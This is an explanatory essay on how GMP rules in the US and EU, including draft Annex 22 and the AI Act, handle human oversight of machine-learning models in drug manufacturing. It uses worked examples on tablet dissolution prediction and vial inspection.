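# Human oversight of automated decisions in medicines manufacturing: when it is needed and who should do it

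## What "human in the loop" means in medicines manufacturing

Medicine manufacturers work under good manufacturing practice (GMP), legally backed rules for making a medicine consistently to its quality standard. Testing the finished product is not enough because most laboratory tests destroy the tablet or vial they measure, so a firm tests a small sample and has to trust the way it made the rest. Much of GMP therefore concerns who weighs, who checks, who signs, and who may stop a batch.

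Computer models have begun to take over parts of this work, including sorting images of vials, reading laboratory results, adjusting machines and drafting reports. "Human in the loop" commonly means that a person makes or confirms a decision to which a model contributes. Engineers and regulators use the term for several jobs that happen at different times and require different skills. A person who does one of these jobs well may have no chance of noticing an error that only another job would reveal.

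### One batch of tablets

Suppose a US firm makes a batch of 400,000 tablets, each with 100 mg of active ingredient. The firm is subject to Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211), *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), which is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code.

Before production starts, one person prepares and signs a master record with the ingredients, weights, instructions, tests and limits. A second person independently checks and signs it. Each batch gets its own copy, the batch record, in which staff enter dates, equipment, weights, test results and the names of those who performed and checked each significant step. A quality unit, independent of production, approves or rejects ingredients, procedures and finished tablets.

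An operator weighs out 40 kg of active ingredient. A second person examines each container to confirm that the quality unit released the ingredient, that the weight matches the batch record and that the label is right. One person adds the ingredient to the mixer while another verifies the addition. Once the press is running, staff take samples and test how much the tablets vary in weight, how quickly they fall apart and how fast the drug dissolves.

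At the end, someone calculates the yield and a colleague verifies the figure. In theory, 40 kg gives 400,000 tablets. If the press produces 372,000, the yield is 93 percent, and if the master record sets a minimum of 95 percent, the firm has to investigate. The investigation must also cover any other batches that the same fault may have affected.

Smaller things go wrong too. Perhaps the mixer ran for 18 minutes when the procedure allows 15. That is a deviation, a departure from an approved procedure or standard, which staff must record, classify and investigate. Before the tablets leave the factory, the quality unit reviews the whole batch record, deviations included. (In the European Union a named individual, the Qualified Person, must also certify each batch.)

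Validation is documented evidence, gathered in advance, that a process, a test method or a computer system reliably does what it should. For the mixer, it might consist of trial batches in which 15 minutes of mixing spread the drug evenly. Much of the argument over human oversight is about how far a firm may rely on this general evidence about its equipment instead of checking each batch during production.

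### When a machine takes one of the two places

Many steps in making the tablet batch involve two people, one who does the work and another who checks it. Once a machine does the weighing, it is no longer obvious who fills these two roles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem long before anyone proposed using neural networks in tablet manufacturing.

Section 211.68, which dates from 1978, covers automated equipment. The current text, in eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, permits computers and other automatic equipment that perform a function satisfactorily, provided that the firm routinely calibrates, inspects or checks them under a written programme. Staff must also check a computer system's inputs and outputs. How thoroughly and how often they do so depends on how complex and reliable the system is. Under paragraph (c), automated equipment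 plus one person checking can satisfy a requirement for two people in listed operations, including dispensing and adding ingredients, calculating yields and cleaning major equipment. If an automatic dispenser weighs out 40 kg of an ingredient, one person has to check that it did so properly.

The FDA added that paragraph in 2008, presenting it as a clarification of its position since 1978. The comments it received and its replies, published in the Federal Register (2008), resemble present-day disputes about AI. Several commenters argued that a validated system with real-time alarms needs no human verification. The FDA disagreed, saying that someone must still verify that the system is running as planned and watch for abnormalities. It cited its 1995 warning that computers malfunction, that a malfunction could put a defective product on the market, and that "no automated system exists that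 can completely substitute for human oversight and supervision."

Another comment argued that validation is itself an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person watching at the time. The FDA replied that confirming a machine's validated status cannot replace checking what the machine actually did. The reply is correct in that a validated dispenser can still jam, but the agency gave no figures on how often a person checking finds a malfunction. It assumed that people are good at this kind of checking, which is an empirical question.

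The FDA made some concessions on what the check involves. It reworded the paragraph to make clear that a person did not have to repeat every automatic calculation by hand. When one commenter raised biotechnology processes that add components over long periods, the agency answered that nobody need witness each addition in person, so long as the firm has a suitable system of human oversight. So by 2008 the FDA already accepted that a person could supervise some operations without watching every step.

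The FDA would not accept the reverse arrangement, in which a machine checks a person. A commenter described an operator who adds an ingredient by hand while a bar-code system confirms that it is the right one. The FDA acknowledged that such a system might be possible but declined to change the rule. It also kept laboratory records out of paragraph (c). It reasoned that a person typically starts an automated test and makes sure the equipment works, so that person counts as performing the test, and a second person must still review the record.

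European guidance differs from the American rule. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's GMP guide that covers computerised systems, calls for an additional check on critical data entered by hand, by either "a second operator" or "validated electronic means". An older version from PIC/S, an international scheme through which GMP inspectorates cooperate, gave the weight and batch number of an ingredient at dispensing as its example. Under the European text, software can therefore do the second check on a weight that an operator types in. The two rules are not fully comparable, because the European clause concerns the accuracy of a record and the American one concerns a physical container.

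More broadly, Annex 11 requires that when a computerised system replaces a manual operation, product quality, process control and quality assurance do not fall and the overall risk of the process does not rise. Firms should also evaluate their systems periodically, including incidents, deviations, performance and reliability. Both provisions apply to AI, although neither mentions it. In 2025 the Commission and PIC/S consulted on a revised Annex 11 and a new draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*, the EU has put GMP for veterinary medicines into a directly binding regulation, which has been in force since 16 July 2026 and covers computerised systems as well as other subjects.

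These rules depend on a person being able to tell whether the machine did its job. This is easy with a dispenser, because the person can check that the scale reads 40.0 kg. It is harder with a neural network that uses the force and speed of the press to predict how fast the tablets will dissolve. The person might see a prediction of 87 percent dissolved after 30 minutes, but nothing on the screen shows whether it is right. To find out, someone would have to do the work the model was meant to save and dissolve some tablets.

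### Four jobs with one name

The dissolution model can keep people busy in four ways, and all four go by the name "human in the loop".

During development, people label the data and test the model before it is used. Analysts dissolve tablets from many batches, and the model learns to predict the results they record. Process experts, who know the manufacturing step in depth, judge whether those batches represent normal production. The team then tests the model on tablets it has not seen. If the analysts' measurements are wrong, the model will learn the errors. If a supplier changes an ingredient two years later, no one will be able to detect the change from the original labels.

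**Deciding on a model's advice.** The model displays its prediction, and an operator decides each time whether to adjust the press. How much the operator adds depends on whether they have independent grounds to disagree, such as a recent laboratory result or long experience of how the product behaves. Without such grounds, they can only accept the prediction or reject it on a hunch.

In output review, a person examines individual results from the model. A firm can limit this review to selected results and let the rest take effect automatically. It might select results near the acceptance limit, or a random sample. It might also set a confidence threshold, a score below which the system marks a result as undecided and refers it to a person. Such a threshold saves a lot of labour, but a wrong result with a high score never reaches the reviewer unless it happens to fall in a random sample.

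Here, a model decides alone when its result triggers the next step without anyone confirming it first. People can still monitor the model by tracking its performance and input data over many results, which can reveal faults that no single result shows. Suppose the model's predictions usually miss the laboratory value by about 4 percentage points in either direction (a standard deviation of 4). Then the supplier changes an ingredient and every prediction comes out 2 points too high. A reviewer who compares one prediction with one laboratory result won't notice, because an error of 2 points is ordinary. Over 100 comparisons, the average error has an uncertainty of only 0.4 points (4 divided by the square root of 100), and a shift of 2 points is five times that. Someone tracking the average will therefore see the shift, but some of the tablets may already have been sold.

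In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes the same problem at a client's factory. He says the client's reviewers approved a model's results one by one, each of them plausible, and found the error only when they compared a few months of results side by side. This is a single anecdote, but judging by the arithmetic, such cases should not be rare.

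Monitoring has the opposite weakness, because a single bad prediction among 10,000 good ones barely moves an average. If that prediction lets a defective batch through, the monitoring chart will still look fine. Output review could catch the bad prediction if the firm's selection rule sends it to a person.

### Kinds of model

Which of these jobs makes sense depends partly on what sort of model it is. Six labels recur in discussions of medicines manufacturing.

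| Type | Where its answers come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Physical or chemical laws | A mass and energy balance that gives the moisture left in granules in a dryer |
| Statistical | A relation fitted to measurements, such as a regression | A calibration that turns a near-infrared spectrum into the content of active ingredient |
| Hybrid | Physical laws, with data filling in what the laws leave open | A cell-culture model with material balances and machine-learned growth rates |
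| Static learned | Patterns in training examples, with parameters frozen before use | An image model that counts colonies on an agar plate |
| Adaptive | Patterns in data, with parameters that keep changing during use | A controller that updates itself after every batch |
| Generative | Patterns in very large collections of text or images, from which it produces new ones | A language model that drafts a deviation report |

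A model can have more than one of these labels. "Mechanistic" and "statistical" describe where its structure comes from, and "static" and "adaptive" describe whether it keeps changing after testing. A statistical calibration, for example, is usually also static. A model is still static if a firm retrains it on new data, tests it again and then freezes it.

These differences affect how a person can oversee a model. A process expert can check a mechanistic model's prediction against the physical laws behind it. If the dryer model implies that more water left the granules than went in, for example, something is wrong. A learned model can't be checked this way, and it tends to be less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, so someone has to know what those data were. An adaptive model keeps changing after it passes its tests, so the version in use is no longer the version that was tested.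 Generative models commonly have probabilistic output, meaning that identical inputs may give different results, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. Draft Annex 22 would exclude adaptive and generative models from critical applications, which are those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

Companies emphasize these distinctions. According to the European Medicines Agency's report *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting* (2024), the drug maker GSK described its mechanistic process models as easy to explain and in need of little maintenance, and wanted regulators to set their expectations by model class and impact. GSK was talking about its own models and had an interest in lighter rules for them, but the underlying point seems sound, at least for processes whose physics people understand well.

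### How much rests on the prediction

"Impact" is the other half of GSK's request. It is usually rated on a scale from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry agree on technical guidelines. The ICH's Points to Consider for its guidelines Q8, Q9 and Q10 (on development, risk management and quality systems) defines three levels of impact, based on how much the assurance of quality depends on the model.

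A low-impact model supports development. GSK classed its own models as low-impact, including one of dry granulation (pressing powder into granules) that helped it find good machine settings with over 60 percent fewer laboratory experiments. A medium-impact model helps to assure quality but is not the only evidence of it. A model that predicts when granulation is complete would usually be medium-impact, because the firm still tests the tablets afterwards. A high-impact model's prediction is itself a significant indicator of the product's quality. The dissolution model becomes high-impact once the firm stops dissolving tablets and releases batches based on the predicted value.

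The level therefore depends on how a model is used, so the same software can move from low to high without any change to its code.

EMA's Quality Innovation Group (QIG), a team of GMP inspectors and quality assessors, later wrote preliminary considerations that rank process models by "risk" rather than "impact". In its *Submission of comments on 'Preliminary QIG Considerations regarding Pharmaceutical Process Models'*, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) asked whether the change of word was intentional, and whether a high-impact model could pose only a low or medium risk to the product once all the other controls around it are considered. EFPIA also argued that if end-product testing controls the quality attributes that a model affects, the model is inherently low risk, however sophisticated it may be.

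That argument holds for faults that the final test can find. If a bad prediction makes the whole batch dissolve too slowly, testing a handful of tablets will show it. If it spoils one tablet in 10,000, a sample of 100 has roughly a one percent chance of including a bad one. Final testing therefore gives good protection against batch-wide faults but almost none against rare ones. EFPIA also had an interest in the outcome, because a higher risk class means filing more documents with regulators and making more filings whenever the model changes.

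### The October 2023 meeting

The Quality Innovation Group hosted companies and academics on 12 and 13 October 2023 to discuss process models and AI. Besides the group's own members, 57 people from industry, 16 academics and 42 regulators from national authorities took part, along with guests from the American and Japanese agencies. Early on, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, a professional association, said its members wanted guidance that describes people's responsibilities in digital manufacturing.

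EMA reports that on the second day, regulators were concerned about firms using AI models without knowing how to implement them properly. They asked whether such models require new roles and expertise, and industry suggested involving data scientists and process experts in validation. The regulators then raised the human in the loop as part of monitoring and controlling a model's performance. They wanted to discuss when a human is needed and what that person's role would be.

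Industry participants said that people are needed, for example to train models, and that a firm can shift the balance between autonomy and human involvement as a model matures and confidence in it grows. They said firms would have no human in the loop only for decision-making AI models and would consider one in all other cases.

As a policy, this is backwards because it would remove the person where the model has the most authority. It is also hard to reconcile with section 211.68, which lets an automatic dispenser work without anyone's approval but still requires a person to check that it worked. More charitably, the speakers may have meant only that when a model makes a decision, by definition nobody else is making it. That is true but not very helpful, because it covers only one of the four jobs (deciding on a model's advice). The regulators had asked about monitoring, but industry seems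 to have replied about decisions.

Presenters had already used the phrase loosely. An Austrian research centre applied it to algorithms that send suggestions to a plant operator. Roche applied it to the experts who repeatedly analyse the test samples for an inspection machine, and used a separate term, "human in the development loop", for the vendor's engineers. Unsurprisingly, industry asked for defined terminology after the exchange.

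Under "Challenge 8", EMA's report describes "human in the loop" as a new term that current GMP guidelines do not address. It adds that firms may need new roles for personnel, depending on how well people know and understand the models. It proposes evaluating whether a human is needed based on the type of model and the type of application. As follow-up, the group would consider guidance on what it expects when people monitor models. The report attributes these challenges and solutions to stakeholders, so they are not binding. The regulators were firm, however, that a human Qualified Person decides whether to release a batch, regardless of any earlier decisions made by models.

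The headings "type of model and type of application" are sensible, but they don't yet establish what oversight is needed. The dissolution model is a static neural network in every application, yet the human work differs. When development scientists use it to choose experiments, careful testing beforehand may be enough, because the next experiment will expose a bad prediction. When the press operator uses it for advice, the operator needs the training and independent information to overrule it. If it replaces the laboratory test, somebody must keep dissolving a few tablets for as long as the model is in use, because otherwise there is nothing to compare its predictions with.

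At least two other factors matter: whether anyone would notice a failure, and how many items there are to check. The same report, in another entry, lists "detectability of failure" among possible criteria for classifying algorithms. A wrong prediction is much less worrying if later tests will reveal the error than if nothing downstream can. As for volume, a person can read every draft deviation report, since a quality department writes them one at a time. A press makes tablets far faster than anyone can look at them, and nobody can inspect 400,000 with the same care, so a firm that wants human oversight there has to decide which tablets a person will see and who will monitor the figures for the rest.

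## Draft Annex 22: when human review makes up for reduced model testing

In October 2023, European regulators asked industry when a model needs human oversight and what the person overseeing it should do. In July 2025 they published a partial answer, draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide. Under the draft, a firm that has fully tested a static model can let it act without anyone reviewing its individual results. If a person makes the decision and the model only informs it, the firm may test the model less, but it has to monitor how well that person works, and someone may have to check every result.

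EMA's working group of GMP inspectors wrote the draft with PIC/S, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The industry commentator Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds that the FDA and its British counterpart took part as observers. He also notes that manufacturers who export to the EU must meet EU GMP wherever they operate, so the annex would affect many manufacturers outside Europe.

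### Which models the draft covers

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies only to models used in critical applications whose function comes from training on data. It does not cover a dryer model built on a mass and energy balance, which falls under Annex 11 like other software.

A model must also be static and deterministic. "Deterministic" here means only that the same input always gives the same output. An image classifier that gives a tablet a score of 0.93 for "cracked" is deterministic if it returns 0.93 every time for the same photograph, even though the score is a probability. Adaptive models, models with probabilistic output and generative models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft annex lists large language models, the kind behind chatbots, as generative models.

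Firms may still use generative models for non-critical work, but someone with adequate qualifications and training must always take responsibility for whether the outputs suit their purpose. Draft Annex 22 calls this "human-in-the-loop". It does not specify how that person should check whether an output is suitable, and the rest of the annex contains only principles that firms "may" consider in such cases.

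So a language model in a non-critical job always has a responsible person, while a static model in a critical job may run with nobody reviewing its results. This makes more sense if the person is there to fill a gap in the evidence about the model than if oversight should increase with the stakes, which would seem to require the reverse. The clauses on human decisions also support the first explanation.

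### What a firm gives and gets

Full testing is a lot of work. A process expert first approves a description of the intended use, including common and rare variations in the input, and sets the acceptance criteria. The firm then tests the model on data that its developers have not used. The data must include enough examples of every relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect, to give adequate statistical confidence, and the firm must verify the labels.

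That requirement is hard to meet when defects are rare. Suppose a model inspects tablets for cracks. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of cracked tablets, the firm has to test it on about 300 of them with no misses. (A model that misses 1 percent would catch all 300 only about 5 percent of the time.) If one tablet in 10,000 is cracked, the firm would have to search some 3 million tablets to find 300, unless it cracks some on purpose. With 30 cracked tablets and no misses, the firm can claim with the same confidence only that the miss rate is below roughly 10 percent.

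A firm in this position might leave the decision with an operator and use the model as an aid. Clause 3.3 applies when a model gives input to an operator's decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The description of the intended use must then include the operator's responsibility, and the firm should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the firm should keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested, someone may also have to review or test every output.

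The condition about reduced testing is easy to miss. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, from the GMP training organisation ECA, summarises both clauses without it, so they seem to apply to every model that advises a person. As the draft stands, neither clause covers an operator who takes advice from a fully tested model.

Bhandari, the consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, calls the arrangement a trade and thinks the human side is harder. In his experience, most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

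Draft Annex 22 does not limit how far a firm may reduce testing, or explain what consistent performance means. It also sets no target for the combined performance of the model and the operator, which seems to me the bigger omission. Suppose the model finds 90 of 100 cracked tablets. An operator who inspects every tablet afresh might find eight of the ten that the model missed, for a total of 98. An operator who mostly trusts the model might find only one, for a total of 91. In both cases, the firm's records would show that the operator reviewed every output.

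To learn which kind of operator it has, the firm would have to slip cracked tablets that the model misses into the operator's work, and it was already short of those. It can still get some evidence by reusing the same few tablets with several operators. An experienced inspector also has a track record from manual work, but built that record without a model's verdict on the screen.

Drapeau suggests testing the person and the system together, as sterile manufacturers do with operators and equipment. In an aseptic process simulation, operators carry out a whole filling run with a nutrient medium in place of the medicine. The result depends on both the operators and the equipment, and skilled operators cannot make up for an inadequate room. He would likewise test a specific person with a specific version of a system on a defined task, against criteria set in advance. The draft neither prohibits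 nor requires this.

The table shows what the draft expects for each type of model in each type of application.

| Model | Critical application | Non-critical application |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic, fully tested | Allowed. People set criteria, approve the tests and monitor the model. No duty to review each output | Outside the annex |
| Static and deterministic, tested less, with a person deciding | Allowed. The firm also monitors the operator and keeps records. Someone may have to review every output | Outside the annex |
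| Static and deterministic, tested less, acting alone | No specific provision | Outside the annex |
| Adaptive, or non-generative with probabilistic output | Should not be used | Outside the annex, with no specific duty of human review |
| Generative, including language models | Should not be used | Allowed. A qualified person is always responsible for whether outputs are suitable |

Draft Annex 22 is unclear on whether a model that acts alone can be tested less. Clause 2.3 ties all the annex's activities to risk, so a firm could argue that a lower-risk model needs less testing even without an operator. But the draft mentions "diminished" testing only where a person makes the decision, so an inspector could reasonably reject this argument.

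### The people a fully tested model still needs

People must judge whether a static model is good enough, even when nobody reviews its outputs. Clause 4.3 requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the firm has to know how well its people do the job today. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured this. He cites no survey to support the claim, but the clause would be hard to apply without that measurement.

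Even with good measurements, the comparison can be unclear. Suppose inspectors catch 85 percent of bad tablets and wrongly reject 2 percent of good ones, while the model catches 92 percent and wrongly rejects 4 percent. Patients are better off with the model, but the firm throws away more good tablets. The draft lists both kinds of accuracy as possible metrics but doesn't explain whether a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The clause also requires little of the model where people perform badly. If inspectors catch 60 percent of bad tablets, a model that catches 61 percent satisfies it, although the process expert can demand more.

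Clause 4.3 fits less well when the operator still makes the decision. The model then replaces nobody, so there is arguably no baseline to meet. The operator could perform worse with the model than without it, and the firm would notice only if it compared the operator's current performance with results from before it introduced the model.

Under Clause 8, the system should record during testing which features of the input contributed to a decision, using feature attribution where applicable. SHAP, for example, estimates how much each feature contributed, LIME fits a simpler model around a single prediction, and a heat map highlights the parts of an image that mattered. Someone then reviews these features before the firm approves the test results. If a firm photographed all its cracked tablets on a day when the conveyor was scratched, a model could score very well by detecting the scratch,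 and a heat map might reveal this. The clause applies during testing, so operators need not see any explanation in daily work. Experiments on reviewers could test whether explanations would help them.

Under clause 9.2, the firm should consider having the model mark a result "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The draft does not specify who settles undecided results, though presumably a person does. That person will see the hardest tablets, so their accuracy on ordinary tablets will overstate their accuracy on these. Since the model is fully tested, clause 3.3 does not require the firm to monitor that person.

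Once the model is in use, clauses 10.3 and 10.4 require regular monitoring of its performance and of whether the input data still lie within the intended use. Performance monitoring depends on people continuing to check a sample of tablets, but input monitoring does not. For example, if a lamp above the conveyor dims, the average brightness of the photographs falls straight away, while a rise in missed cracks shows up only after someone has re-inspected enough tablets. The draft does not assign either task to a particular role.

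The case of Bhandari's client shows why reviewing every output cannot replace this monitoring. The client used a model trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site to classify deviations by risk at a packaging site. When reports lacked words such as "sterile", the model rated the deviations low or at most medium, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved every classification, and reviewing every output is the most that clause 10.5 calls for. A check on the inputs could have shown early that reports from the packaging site did not resemble the training data. The tool also proposed content for corrective actions, so it may have been a generative model of the kind the draft excludes from critical work, but a static classifier could fail in the same way. Adding a reviewer does not exempt a firm from the monitoring clauses, which apply to every model within the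 draft's scope.

### ISPE's objections

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), which in 2023 had asked for guidance on people's responsibilities, submitted its comments on 7 October 2025, the last day of the consultation. In almost all of them, ISPE (2025) asks for more freedom for industry. The drafters gave almost no reasons for their exclusions, so it is hard to weigh ISPE's objections against their thinking, but one can ask whether the rest of the annex would still work with ISPE's changes.

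ISPE objects that sorting applications into critical and non-critical is too coarse, and would prefer the annex to build on ICH's three levels of model impact. I think this is partly right. The draft does allow for degrees within critical applications, because clause 2.3 ties the work to risk and clause 10.5 ties the amount of output review to how critical the process is. But the exclusions are all or nothing. For example, an adaptive version of the granulation model would usually have medium impact under the ICH scheme. Under the draft, it is either unacceptable or subject to no specific rule, depending on whether its effect on quality counts as "direct".

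The draft does not define "direct impact". ISPE worries that firms will interpret the term too cautiously and hold back from useful applications, but they could just as easily interpret it too loosely. A firm might claim that its language model has no direct impact on a batch because a person approves everything it writes. The draft's structure counts against this claim, because clause 3.3 concerns models that inform a human decision and the whole annex applies only to critical applications. Having a person between the model and the product therefore cannot be enough to make the impact indirect. Still, firms should not have to infer this, and ISPE's request for a definition is reasonable.

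ISPE's objection to clause 10.5 is weaker, because review of every output is only a possibility under the clause, and only where a firm has cut back on testing. ISPE warns that requiring people to review or test every output may discourage firms from using machine learning, and would prefer automated monitoring that flags anomalies to process experts. But a firm that finds the review too burdensome can test the model properly instead.

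Automated flags also face the original problem, because a firm with too few cracked tablets to test its model has too few to test whether the flags appear when they should. ISPE's replacement wording would let the criticality of the process and the level of testing "inform" the level of review, which is close to the existing clause. ISPE did not comment on clause 3.3, so it apparently did not object to monitoring operators.

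ISPE also wants regulators to allow adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications, with controls that match the risk and consideration of where people should intervene. The case for allowing them differs by type of model.

Adaptive models fit the rest of the annex badly. Under clause 10.1, the firm must evaluate any change to the model and decide whether to test again. A model that updates itself after every batch would therefore need an evaluation after every batch. Freezing and testing each new version before use would make the model static, and the draft already permits static models. A firm could perhaps limit how far the parameters can change and test the model at those limits. ISPE mentions "self-validating models" as a future possibility but does not explain how they would work.

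The exclusion of probabilistic output is harder to defend. A firm can run a frozen model 100 times on the same input and measure how much the answers vary. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate cell-based potency assays, whose results naturally vary, by characterising the variation and setting limits on it.

Drapeau describes four further problems with language models. A firm that buys a model from a vendor cannot show that the firm's test documents were absent from the training data. The model's explanation of its reasoning is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer. The probability it assigns to a word doesn't measure whether the sentence is true. The vendor may also change the model without the firm noticing.

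ISPE suggests other metrics for advanced models, including the Brier score, relevance and coherence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (a prediction of 0.9 for an event that occurs scores 0.01), so it suits models that assign probabilities to events that can be checked. Relevance and coherence are poor substitutes for accuracy, because a deviation report can have both and still misidentify which valve stuck open.

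A person who knows the equipment might catch that error. In critical applications, Draft Annex 22 allows such a person's review to compensate for limited testing of a static model, but it allows no amount of human review to make a language model acceptable. The draft does not explain the difference. One reason may be that a firm can learn how a static classifier tends to fail and train its operators to look for those failures, whereas a language model's errors are more varied and come in fluent prose. That would justify considerable caution, but I am less sure that it justifies excluding a static language model from every narrow task that a firm could test well.

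### The 2026 workshop

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to consider allowing generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they were still listening and had no position on the points raised.

They seem to have changed their position since then. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports on an April talk by Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group. By then the review of comments was complete, and one of the main themes in them was that the guidance should not ban specific technologies. Cuddy told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group would decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and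 focus instead on a model's impact on quality and patient safety, and on how firms can reduce the risks. Such a change would make human oversight more important, because it is one of the main ways firms propose to reduce those risks.

EMA held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session on the first day and a closed one for the drafting group on the second. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for experts. Many concern guardrails, controls around a model meant to prevent, detect or contain bad output. EMA asked what level and form of human oversight is "still required when guardrails are implemented", and whether this is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

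In clause 3.3 of the draft, a person makes up for missing tests. At the workshop, EMA instead assumed that guardrails were in place and asked how much human work remains. The answer depends on how well the guardrails work, and EMA asked what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would show that. It also asked how a firm can ensure timely escalation when a guardrail fails or detects uncertainty, which suggests that it still expects someone to be available to respond.

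EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) set aside 35 minutes for a presentation on human oversight and accountability, led by Andrea Kurz of the industry federation EFPIA, and 20 minutes for questions. Industry associations provided the leads for all six topics. EMA also invited academics, but the programme relied heavily on people who want the exclusions relaxed.

EMA expects the workshop to produce a report. In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. The inspectors' work plan, as summarised in ECA's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, schedules the final text to go to the European Commission by the end of 2026. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November 2026.

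### The EMA–FDA principles and the AI Act

The ten principles for good AI practice in drug development, which EMA and the FDA jointly published in January 2026, do not settle when a person must be involved, such as whether someone should look at each tablet. The FDA's notice, carried by EIN Presswire, lists "human-centric by design" first and a risk-based approach second, and the other principles include multidisciplinary expertise and life cycle management. *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish legal news article on Infor.pl, reports that the principles extend to manufacturing but are not binding. It describes the human-centric principle as developing and using AI in line with ethical values.

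Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding, applies only to high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding a system's limits, staying alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and overriding or stopping it. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and that product needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

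Annex I of the AI Act does not include EU medicines law, and Annex III does not list the manufacture of medicines, so on a plain reading Article 14 does not cover a model that predicts dissolution or looks for cracked tablets. Draft Annex 22 uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, as ISPE noticed, but that does not make the Act's duties apply. EU legislators have since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. At the June 2026 meeting, Commission staff took on the task of working out what the Omnibus means for medicines regulation, so an official view may follow.

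Article 14 could still apply in a tablet factory for another reason. Annex III includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, and clause 3.3 of the draft requires firms to monitor operators who make decisions with the help of a lightly tested model. If a firm bought an AI system for this monitoring, such as one that scores how often each operator overrules the model, that system could be high-risk under the Act even though the model the operators check is not.

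## Inspecting filled vials with image classifiers

A manufacturer of injectable medicines has to inspect every filled vial for particles, cracks, faulty seals and wrong fill levels. Gassenbauer's master's thesis, *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (2025), cites an estimate that a machine inspects 300 units a minute and a person 3.67, which means one machine does the work of about 82 inspectors. At that rate, a vial leaves the machine every fifth of a second, so nobody can confirm each result before the next one arrives.

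Draft Annex 22 would let a fully tested static model accept and reject vials on its own. People would then protect patients mainly through tests before the model is used and checks around the machine.

### Roche's inspection robot

At the October 2023 meeting, Roche presented a robotic unit that inspects every container in small and medium-sized batches. As EMA describes it, the unit has six camera stations and several robotic arms that can handle containers of different types and shapes. Roche can decide station by station whether to use a neural network.

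Conventional inspection machines use rules that engineers write, such as rejecting any vial with a dark spot above a certain size. Glass thickness, reflections and air bubbles vary, and ISPE's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* reports that no set of rules can cover all this variation, so the machines reject good units. A neural network instead learns to recognise defects from labelled pictures.

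In Roche's plan, the equipment vendor's experts train the networks, and Roche then installs the locked (static) algorithm in its own factory. Roche qualifies it by running test kits through the unit. These kits are sets of containers that process experts have already inspected many times, so Roche knows which ones the unit should reject. Both groups of experts finish this work before the unit inspects its first commercial batch.

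Roche thought the unit belonged in its GMP documentation and did not need to be registered in the marketing application, because firms already treat human inspectors and conventional machines that way. If regulators agree, the assessors who approve the medicine will not review the networks. Only a GMP inspector visiting the factory would have a chance to ask how Roche tested them.

Roche claimed better detection and fewer false alarms than conventional machines, but EMA's report contains no figures. Roche planned to put the unit into its factories within one to two years, so by late 2025, but does not seem to have confirmed publicly that it did. EMA's report doesn't name the unit's vendor. Stevanato Group's *Vision Robot Unit for Visual Inspection* advertises a similar machine for products in clinical trials or early sales, and Packaging World's *Humanlike robotic visual inspection for vials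 syringes and more* reported that the first one was due to reach an unnamed customer around the start of 2021. Roche's unit may be the same type of machine, but a similar name and design are weak evidence.

Other companies have been more open. According to Packaging Connections' *Amgen Invests in AI-Assisted Packaging Inspection*, Amgen added deep learning to a 13-station syringe inspection machine it had installed in Puerto Rico in 2015. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Deep learning based inspection* describes an ampoule line in France where the drug maker Aspen replaced manual inspection. Twelve cameras take up to 14 images of each ampoule because a particle may not be visible in all of them. These trade articles show that firms have adopted the technology, but they are poor evidence of how well it works.

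### Measuring human inspectors

Annex 1 of the EU's GMP guide, which covers sterile medicines, requires automated inspection to detect known defects and to "be equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods" (clause 8.32, quoted in full by Burazer, Artau and colleagues in *A View on the Revised Annex 1 Requirements on Visual Inspection Processes*). The firm therefore has to measure how well its human inspectors perform first, as it would under the similar clause in draft Annex 22.

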